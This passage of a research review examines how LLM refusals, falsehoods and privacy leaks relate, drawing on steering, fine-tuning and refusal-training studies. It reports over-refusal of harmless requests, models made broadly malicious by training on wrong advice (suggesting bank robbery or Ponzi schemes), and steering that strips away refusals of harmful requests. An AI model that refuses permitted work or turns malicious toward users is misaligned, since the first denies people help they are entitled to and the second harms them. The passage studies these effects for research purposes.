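Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. "There is no answer" is closer to "I do not know" than to "I must not", although a question with no answer differs from one whose answer the model lacks. Du and Hu compared a direction for recognizing unanswerable questions with the direction for safety refusal.

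| Study | Compared with safety refusal | Models | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge refusal | 7 to 12 billion parameters | 0.70 to 0.79 at the peak layer |
| Itai and colleagues | Unknown facts | 4 billion | 0.19 at the most effective layers |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions | 1.7 to 70 billion | 0.09 on average |
| Aaliyan | Knowledge refusal | 8 billion | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

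For Gemma-2-9B, Son and colleagues report 0.71 and Aaliyan reports 0.12, although they chose the layer differently. Differences between models therefore do not explain the disagreement, and the prompts and the method of comparison probably matter more. When Du and Hu compared whole directions, the similarity averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. About four-fifths of the similarity came from features that also vary among answerable prompts, such as topic and format. Without those features, the average fell to 0.09. Removing them could also remove some genuine overlap, but the drop shows how easily the prompts can produce a high figure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where a plain difference of averages picked up topic and how current the information was, as well as the signal for "I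 do not know".

Another possible explanation is that Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models declined, so both of their directions include declining itself. Du and Hu's models usually answered the impossible questions or noted the problem without refusing, so their direction mostly reflects recognition. Models could recognise each reason for declining separately but use a shared process to decline. Aaliyan's results count against this, because Llama declined 82 per cent of the questions it could not answer and the similarity was still close to zero. An intervention that cut its safety refusals from 98 to 16 per cent also left its knowledge refusals at 88 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

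Directions with low similarity can still affect the same refusals. Itai and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.19, yet steering along either the direction for unknown facts or the one for harmful requests changed how often the model declined in all three categories. Steering along the direction for ambiguous questions changed how often it declined questions about unknown facts, but not harmful requests. Random directions had no clear effect. A small shared component may therefore be enough for a change to one kind of refusal to affect another, at least in the two models they tested, which had 3 and 4 billion parameters.

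### Eleven directions with one effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier view that a single direction controls all refusal. They compared eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human. The similarity between kinds was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to replies to incomplete or unsupported requests.

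These similarities are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions came from subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes even unrelated directions look alike. If three averages lie at right angles to one another and equally far from a common centre, subtracting one from each of the other two gives directions with a cosine of 0.5. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore arise even if the eleven kinds had nothing in common.

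Steering gives better evidence of a shared component. When Joad and colleagues strengthened any of the directions, the models refused more of the requests they should refuse and more of the harmless ones, at about the same rate. The test set was balanced so that each model started by refusing 50 per cent of each kind. In Gemma, strong steering along any direction raised both refusal rates above 90 per cent, so the model's overall accuracy in choosing what to refuse stayed at about 50 per cent. The choice of direction did affect the style of the responses. Some directions produced remarks about not being human, and others produced brief expressions of confusion or warnings about the law.

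To explain this, they broke the activations into smaller features and found a core set that recurred across the eleven kinds and many that were specific to one or a few. This agrees with Son and colleagues' account of a shared part and a specific part. However, none of the eleven kinds consists simply of facts the model does not know, and none is devoted to private information.

### A shared refusal is not a shared fault

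A common mechanism for declining bears on the treatment test, because one intervention may change several kinds of refusal, but it has little bearing on the cause test. A pharmacist may apologize in the same words when a drug is out of stock and when a customer has no prescription, yet teaching the pharmacist to apologize more readily would not improve the stock records or the checking of prescriptions. Son and colleagues measured the remedy only when it worked, because they kept only prompts that every model handled correctly. This excluded the faults themselves, which are the cases in which a model invented a number or gave out a real one.

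Supporters of a shared treatment can point out that models often have the information they need to decline but answer anyway. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a probe on Llama 3.1 8B that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 per cent accuracy, while the model declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Du and Hu found a similar gap for impossible questions, and steering along their recognition direction changed whether models acknowledged the problem, so the signal can influence the output. For hazardous requests, Joad and colleagues cite research that separates detecting harm from refusing. The faults might then share a weak connection between recognizing a problem and acting on it.

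This is a reasonable argument for training models to act on such signals, but a model would need to learn to act on each one separately. Du and Hu found that safety refusal was nearly unrelated to recognizing impossible questions before instruction training, and that later training barely changed this. They suggest that models may need direct training on impossible questions. A developer who strengthened only the shared tendency to decline would risk the result that Joad and colleagues saw, where refusals of every kind increased but the model got no better at choosing between them.

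### Privacy on its own

Son and colleagues' safety category cannot show how models treat private information, because its single safety direction is an average over 213 sets that cover privacy, danger and other topics. Of these sets, 46 concern personal data, stalking or institutional records, and 20 concern biological and chemical risks, weapons or group violence. The rest include sets on forged documents, cheating in exams and medical advice.

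*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) did isolate privacy, using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Its 500 pairs of scenarios keep the information the same but change the recipient and the conditions. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist in one scenario and with friends at a dinner party in the other. Probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separated appropriate from inappropriate flows almost perfectly. Yet the same models leaked private information in 24 to 39 per cent of 270 scenarios from an existing test of confidentiality. This is the same gap between recognition and behaviour as with unanswerable questions.

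They conclude that privacy, unlike safety or honesty, does not lie along a single direction. When applied to scenarios from another source, the main direction in which their paired scenarios varied scored 0.43 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three such directions together scored 0.77. However, their probe also amounts to a single direction, and it scored up to 0.84, so one direction can indicate fairly well whether a flow of information is appropriate.

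The case for several directions is stronger for changing behaviour. At a moderate strength, steering Llama-3.1 along the probe's direction raised leaks from 24 to 47 per cent. Steering together along separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle cut leaks to 2.6 per cent, though steering along any one of the three alone made them more common. In Llama-2, the combined method at the same strength raised leaks from 24 to 27 per cent. The combined method also lowered the general quality of replies.

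Wang and colleagues did not compare these directions with those for safety or knowledge refusals. The closest evidence is in *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), which found that the direction for a privacy violation changed with the setting, so a probe for one setting may not suit another. Das and Fioretto argue that earlier probes for harm are poorly suited to privacy because they treat harm as a single fixed concept, whereas privacy depends on the relationships between the people involved and can shift during a conversation. They also tested Llama Guard 4, which screens requests for many kinds of harm, including privacy violations, on an assistant that handles insurance information. In single messages, Llama Guard 4 flagged every improper request but also 76 per cent of the legitimate ones, which the researchers had worded to resemble the improper ones.

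## What happens to one fault when another is changed

Suppose a developer changes a model so that it states fewer falsehoods, and it then gives more help with dangerous requests. This would be evidence against a *shared cause*, a single property of the model that produces both faults, because reducing that property should make both rarer. The faults may instead have separate causes but depend on *shared machinery*, such as the same weights. Changing those weights can make one fault rarer and the other more common, but a more precise change should be able to alter one alone. The side effect may also be *collateral damage* from a change that disturbed much of the model. If so, unrelated abilities should also get worse, and a random change of the same size should do similar harm.

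### Steering towards true answers

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found this side effect in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and used it to find a direction for falsehood in the model's activations. Then they steered the model the opposite way and gave it two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject. The results, in per cent, were:

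| Steering strength | TruthfulQA score | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongReject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At the two mildest settings, neither fault changed much. At strength 3 and above, truthfulness clearly improved, but harmful replies increased far more. Even at the strongest setting, the model got about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions wrong.

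The steering probably left most of the model working but disturbed its refusals, which may be easier to disturb than other behaviour. The model kept improving on TruthfulQA, which a broken model should not do, and although some steered replies open with garbled words, they soon become coherent. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also increased harmful replies. Still, strong steering might have broken the model more generally, which would fit the garbled words and the sudden jump at strength 3. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report how the steering affected unrelated abilities, or what a random direction of the same strength would do.

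Mahmoud and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. They scored each head by how much it favoured wrong answers over right ones, and again by how much it favoured refusals over harmful replies. Some heads scored highly on both measures, and disabling twenty of these increased harmful replies, so the twenty heads matter for refusal. The researchers did not report whether disabling them also made answers more truthful. Both scores came from multiple-choice prompts answered with A or B, so a head that helps to pick a letter might score highly on both without being involved in falsehood or refusal.

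Other experiments suggest that much of the trade-off comes from the strength of the steering. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods on three models and normally discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Steering that reduced hallucination usually had small side effects with this filter, but they often more than doubled without it. The gains against hallucination were also modest and inconsistent, so there was less of a change to cause side effects. In one exception, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text in its prompt made it more willing to answer harmful requests and more biased, even when the researchers steered it only on selected prompts.

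The same kind of steering shifted Gemma-2-2B's political views to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. A shared cause of falsehood and political opinion would be unlikely to work in opposite directions in two models, so the political shift looks like a side effect. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so steering one concept also shifts unrelated ones.

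### Holding refusal fixed

If falsehood and refusal only share parts of the model, it should be possible to change one without the other. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals even when the examples are harmless. They split the activity of the shared heads into finer features and identified those connected with refusal but not with hallucination. During training, they removed the part of each update that would have changed these features.

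Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama on common-sense questions raised the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench from 0.8 to 9.2 per cent. Training only a small add-on raised it to 2.9 per cent. With the refusal features held fixed, the rate was 0.6 per cent, and average accuracy on seven ordinary tasks was 75.1 per cent, close to the 76.4 per cent of the add-on without protection. The paper reports an accuracy gain of about 19 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but the gain is about 6 points, because its seven scores for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7 per cent, not the printed 56.2.

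The researchers also mixed some harmful examples into the training data. Harmful replies on AdvBench then reached 55 per cent without protection, 40 per cent when the researchers protected randomly chosen features, and 4 per cent when they protected the refusal features. The difference between protecting random features and refusal features is good evidence that refusal has its own component within the model. But the researchers did not test this protection on the truthfulness steering that had produced the trade-off, so it remains unclear whether it would have prevented the rise to 75 per cent.

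### Removing recited text

Reciting training text and answering factual questions also seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited the weights of OLMo-2, an open model with public training text, to stop it from reciting passages word for word. They measured *curvature*, or how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction.

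A direction that matters only for one memorized passage has a low average curvature. Suppose that a small change in one direction adds 10 to the penalty on one text in 10,000 and nothing on the others, which is an average of 0.001. If a change in another direction adds only 0.1 but does so on every text, its average is a hundred times higher. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore remove a great deal of recitation and leave widely used abilities alone. Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, with these results in per cent:

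| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reciting passages from the training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| School arithmetic problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

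In the 1-billion-parameter version, the same method cut recitation of training passages from 98.5 to 2.8 per cent and of quotations from 98.5 to 27.7 per cent.

The damage was selective, as the edited model's scores on logic and on questions with a supplied article hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, however, it wrote the same working as the original model, down to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall, like recitation, depend on specialized directions in the weights. They don't know whether this is because models memorize sums or because precise calculation depends on mechanisms that are easily disrupted.

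The edit harmed recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. A developer who used this edit to stop a model from reciting private phone numbers would probably also make it worse at recalling little-known facts, such as a local library's number. Reducing leaks would then increase errors, which can happen if the two faults share machinery but should not happen if they share a cause. The experiment did not test private data, though, or measure whether the edited model stated its wrong answers confidently.

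Part of the loss may come from how broad the edit was. An alternative method, which suppresses a given list of passages, lowered the TriviaQA score only to 76.6 per cent and the arithmetic score to 61.0 per cent. But the model still recited 60 per cent of the quotations, which were not on the list.

### Weights for harmful replies

Harmful replies depend on weights that can be largely separated from the rest of the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for harmful replies but not for ordinary tasks. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful replies and left most other abilities intact, although the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Weights identified from requests for malicious software also mattered for replies involving hate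 speech and physical harm. Factual knowledge could not be separated from other abilities in the same way.

This is good evidence that different kinds of hazardous output share machinery, but it does not extend to falsehoods. The weights for two kinds of harm overlapped substantially, while those for harm and for trivia questions hardly overlapped. The "privacy violation" category consisted of requests for help in violating someone's privacy, not cases of a model reciting a memorized phone number. The separation was also much clearer in models with safety training than in those without. Teaching a model to refuse many kinds of harm may therefore help create the machinery that makes them look like one defect.

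### Training on wrong advice

The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from models that gave malicious replies after being trained only on wrong answers. Earlier research had found that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong answers would have the same effect. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers.

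They then tested each copy on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to its training. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. In every field tested, training on wrong answers made the model broadly malicious, while training on correct answers did not. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it is not simply safety training wearing off.

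In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by giving higher scores to inaccurate answers, without showing it any examples. This also led it to give malicious answers. These could not have come from the tone of the examples, because a score contains far less information than a written answer.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 3 7B in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). After they trained the model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, about 45 per cent of its replies to the same 44 prompts were malicious or harmful. Training on a random 5 per cent of the advice, or about 300 examples, had at least as strong an effect. All ten Qwen and Llama models they tested also became misaligned.

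A defender of the unwanted-text view can argue from this that falsehood and harm come from one underlying tendency to give bad answers. But the training advice was usually harmful as well as false, and a safety classifier rated all the examples used by Paulo and colleagues as unsafe. A model that learns to tell people never to see a doctor may be learning to harm them. If so, the experiment shows only that one kind of harm leads to others.

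### False answers that harm nobody

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, separated falsehood from harm by training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and a very wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned replies to 4 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with over 60 per cent after training on the worst. Its general abilities were largely unaffected. Training on false answers can therefore make a model malicious even when believing those answers would hurt nobody.

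Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this misalignment to a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned a higher probability to the right ones on multiple-choice questions. To test this explanation, they taught the model single false facts, using examples either from a model told to assert the falsehood or from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story examples produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the trained model came to believe the falsehood more deeply. When the examples came from the model told to assert the falsehood, misalignment was greater for facts where the trained model still believed the truth more strongly (a correlation of 0.96).

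Under this explanation, the training resembles practice in lying, which is different from ordinary hallucination. A model that invents a stranger's birthday has no belief about the date to contradict, so inventing one should not make it malicious in the same way. That prediction is untested, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied only facts the model already had beliefs about.

The explanation also does not fit all the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although a model should disbelieve obvious errors more strongly. Their scoring may account for some of the difference, because it treated absurd replies as incoherent, and the models trained on obvious errors gave more of those replies.

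### One character or several features

Wang and colleagues have a different explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including cruel and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate speakers who would give such advice, and so to show their other habits too. The researchers found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations that was more active in all the misaligned copies. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

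The malice and the wrong advice in these models in effect share a cause. However, strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A separate feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. So even in models whose faults came from the same training, falsehood and harm depend partly on different features.

Another explanation, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute to Soligo and others, is that models learn to give bad answers everywhere more easily than to give bad answers only about cars. The faults would then spread together because of how training works, even if they normally arise separately. Orgad and colleagues found that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the model could still learn the narrow bad behaviour. This favours shared machinery over a cause that always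 produces both the narrow and the broad behaviour.

The wrong-advice and steering experiments measured different harms, so their results may not conflict, even though training models towards falsehood and steering them away from it both made them more harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, while the wrong-advice experiments looked mostly for malicious ideas that nobody had asked for. In a smaller Qwen model, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that refusals disappeared at the mildest level of wrongness, whereas misalignment grew with each level. A model can therefore lose its refusals without becoming malicious. Suggesting a bank robbery is malicious, but it is much less dangerous than giving working instructions for a nerve agent. The 44 prompts asked mostly for advice and opinions, so they are a poor test of whether training on wrong advice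 makes a model leak personal data.

Ordinary training data may weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training six models on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, with 18 per cent of its replies misaligned. But Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when only a quarter of the health advice was wrong. Misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model trained on wrong trivia answers that another model had written under a special instruction. When that instruction appeared in a test prompt, 18.4 per cent of the DeepSeek model's replies were misaligned. Including the other model's written reasoning in the training data reduced this to 3.1 per cent.

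Misalignment of this kind is easy to reverse, at least on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that gave malicious replies after training on insecure code, and trained it further on about 120 correct examples. Secure code reduced the malicious replies to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. But the copy trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

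## Experiments with refusal training

Refusal training uses examples, so a model learns to distinguish between its reasons for refusing only if the examples distinguish between them. In many public datasets, the examples include no reason for the refusal.

### The examples models learn from

In 2024, von Recum and colleagues gathered 8,650 refusals from public training datasets, more than half of them from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o suggested a category for each refusal, and one of eight annotators checked it. The "should not" categories include privacy, intellectual property, illegal acts and information hazards in Bostrom's sense. The "cannot" categories include missing skills, false premises and several kinds of missing information. The annotators assigned one category to 72.4 per cent of the refusals and two categories to 25.5 per cent.

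Von Recum and colleagues note that a particular user's private details are almost certainly absent from the training text, so a model that declines to give them may be both unable and forbidden to do so. The collection contained no requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer who trained a model on only these public examples would be relying on it to extend its refusals to the most dangerous requests.

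Four annotators independently labelled 501 of the refusals to test how clear the categories were. All four chose the same category for only 27.5 per cent of them, although at least three agreed for about 70 per cent. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.67. The sample favoured unusual cases, so agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher. Von Recum and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the refusals, which are often one short sentence with no explanation. If a training example reads "Sorry, I can't help with that", the model is trained to give the same response whether the problem was danger, privacy or lack of knowledge.

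These stock phrases seem to cause some over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the replies used in safety training into the stock phrase and the reason that follows it. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on the full replies, and were about as safe.

Newer models usually give a reason when they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to sixteen models and sorted the replies by the reason stated. The models refused 77 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of these refusals they appealed to ethics or the law, in 23 per cent they gave no reason, in 6 per cent they cited the developer's rules, and in 1 per cent they claimed to be unable to comply. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent.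 OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4 per cent.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Some older tests of over-refusal have become too easy to be informative. In August 2026, Jordan ran prompts from ten public test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. On FalseReject, a newer set with the same purpose, they refused between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent. A developer who reported only the XSTest result would greatly understate how often a model refuses safe requests.

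Over-refusal is also common in specialist work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Across nineteen models, the refusal rate for the harmless version was 20 per cent. Some models refused fewer than 1 per cent of all the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9 per cent. Since a third of the prompts were harmless, Kimi must have refused at least 84 per cent of the harmless ones.

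Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the riskiest ones, because a refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model refuses the right things. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions of Claude Opus and was no better at catching risky requests.

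The measure counts refusals of the riskiest prompts as correct, but those prompts described legitimate research, so some of these refusals may be mistakes. A separate set of fifteen prompts had no legitimate purpose. Seven models, including all four from Anthropic, refused these every time, whereas Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. All of Anthropic's refusals on this set came from a content filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat Anthropic's results as a product of the whole service, so those results are weak evidence about how refusal training changes a model's weights.

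### Judging the answer instead of the request

Many refusals depend on how usable the answer would be. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered 263 of them every time it was asked. If the danger comes from the detail in an answer, a model needs options between answering fully and refusing.

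OpenAI changed its safety training because refusals based on a user's apparent intent can depend on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same details of an electrical circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse based on apparent intent, gave full specifications when the request used neutral technical language but refused when the wording was blunter.

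Their alternative, *safe completion*, gives each reply a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them to get the reward. An explanation of why the model is declining, or a suggestion of a safer way to reach the user's goal, counts as helpful. OpenAI's policy permits a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but not practical guidance. With invented scores, the replies to a question about car theft might compare as follows:

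| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Training that rewards only the correct decision to refuse does not reward the third reply more than the second. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the third reply a much higher reward, and any reply with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is.

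Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe completion. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the others. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 per cent of its replies safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found its reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other version's in 30 per cent. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were less severe.

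GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, also made milder mistakes than o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. This gap is less informative than the controlled comparison because GPT-5 is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways.

Other researchers have kept the firm refusal but tried to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's activations so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives. Many current models already do something similar. Li and colleagues found that 39 per cent of refusals included substantive help with a safer alternative.

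Safe completion is probably the best existing example of treating hazardous and privacy-violating outputs the same way. One formula covers illegal acts, hate speech, sexual content and private data. However, the safety score depends on separate written rules for each category, so the developer still has to define dangerous instructions and leaks separately. Neither the safety score nor the helpfulness score is defined by whether the answer is true. An invented birthday breaks no safety rule and can be rated helpful if the grader doesn't have the real date. A developer could multiply in a third score for accuracy, but would then need a way to check the facts.

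### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers use a form of refusal training called *refusal-aware tuning* to reduce falsehoods. *R-Tuning* (2023) was an early version. The developer asks the model a large set of questions with known answers, keeps the examples the model gets right, and replaces the answers to the others with "I don't know". Further training on both groups teaches the model to answer questions like those it got right and decline questions like those it got wrong.

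Refusal training often makes a model decline too much. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which this training lowered a model's accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 per cent on the TriviaQA quiz, and from 24.65 to 15.93 per cent on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The model lost more than a third of its correct answers on each test.

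Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model has learned little about two minor composers but gives the right birthday for one by chance. That question keeps its answer in the training data, while the other's answer is replaced with "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions in almost the same way. It cannot easily learn to treat them differently, so it may learn to decline both, along with similar questions it can answer.

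The second cause is that the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on the ones it had found hard. The probability of the right answer had risen for 69 per cent of the questions where it had been below one half. Some of these answers were still unlikely, but others had become usable, and training the model to say "I don't know" would teach it to withhold them. They propose using that label only for questions on which the model is wrong and uncertain and does not improve with this further training. This reduced over-refusal and gave a better overall balance between truthful and helpful answers.

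Even with good labels, training a model to decline one type of falsehood does not prepare it to decline another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes falsehoods with no basis in what the model knows about the subject, such as an invented birthday for an unknown person, from those that come from a real but misleading association, such as giving the city where a politician made her career as her birthplace. Models trained to decline the first type declined only 28 per cent of the second. Training directly on the second type raised this only to 33 per cent. *R-Tuning* reports that the ability to decline carries over between tasks, which is compatible with this result if the tasks involve similar errors. But refusal training that does not carry over even between types of falsehood is unlikely to extend to privacy-violating and hazardous outputs without examples of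 those too.

Refusal-aware tuning can also spread to harmless requests, as it did in Llama when Son and colleagues put it after safety training.

### How many right answers a model must give up

Better labels can only help as far as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models' limited ability to do this is the main obstacle to eliminating falsehoods. The paper attributes most progress on factual questions to teaching models more facts, and argues that models' awareness of what they don't know has improved much less.

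They measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. In published studies of factual questions, it is usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

In a simulation, Yona and colleagues started with a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers, or 39 of the 75 correct answers per 100 questions. At 0.85, the model would still lose about 28 per cent of its correct answers, or 21 of the 75. The loss falls below 5 per cent only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95, higher than that of any method they found for questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

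Good calibration does not prevent this over-refusal, because any threshold strict enough to block most errors also blocks the many true answers with similar scores. How many true answers are lost depends on how the simulated scores are distributed. Better confidence signals could reduce that number, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers expect to find such signals inside the model. The nearly perfect probes for unanswerable questions in the previous experiments do not settle whether such signals exist, because spotting an invented name is easier than noticing that a plausible date is wrong.

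Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment on training models to confess. The models learned to admit deliberate safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Their explanation is that a model cannot report an error it does not represent as one. If that is right, hazardous outputs and many false ones have different causes, because a model has the information it needs to recognize a violation of its rules but may lack the information it needs to recognize a false date.

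Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt instead of abstaining. The wording should match the model's *intrinsic uncertainty*, meaning how likely it is to give conflicting answers if asked again. If a well-calibrated model has 60 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers, withholding them all removes about 40 errors but also about 60 correct answers. Saying "I think it was 1874, but I'm not sure" keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that any answer may be wrong. Models are currently poor at this, and often sound sure when repeated attempts would produce different answers. The approach also wouldn't help when a model is consistently wrong, because its wording would then be confident too. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and think only more knowledge can fix them.

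Expressing doubt works for an ordinary factual question because the reader can treat the answer as a lead and check it. For hazardous or privacy-violating requests, the model has to withhold the content itself, because the person asking can check a doubtful answer too. A chemist who receives an uncertain recipe for a nerve agent can test it, and a note about which step is doubtful would show where to start. Someone looking for a former partner who has moved away can call a doubtful phone number. The more accurately a model expressed its uncertainty, the more useful its answers would be to both of them.

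### Refusing questions about people

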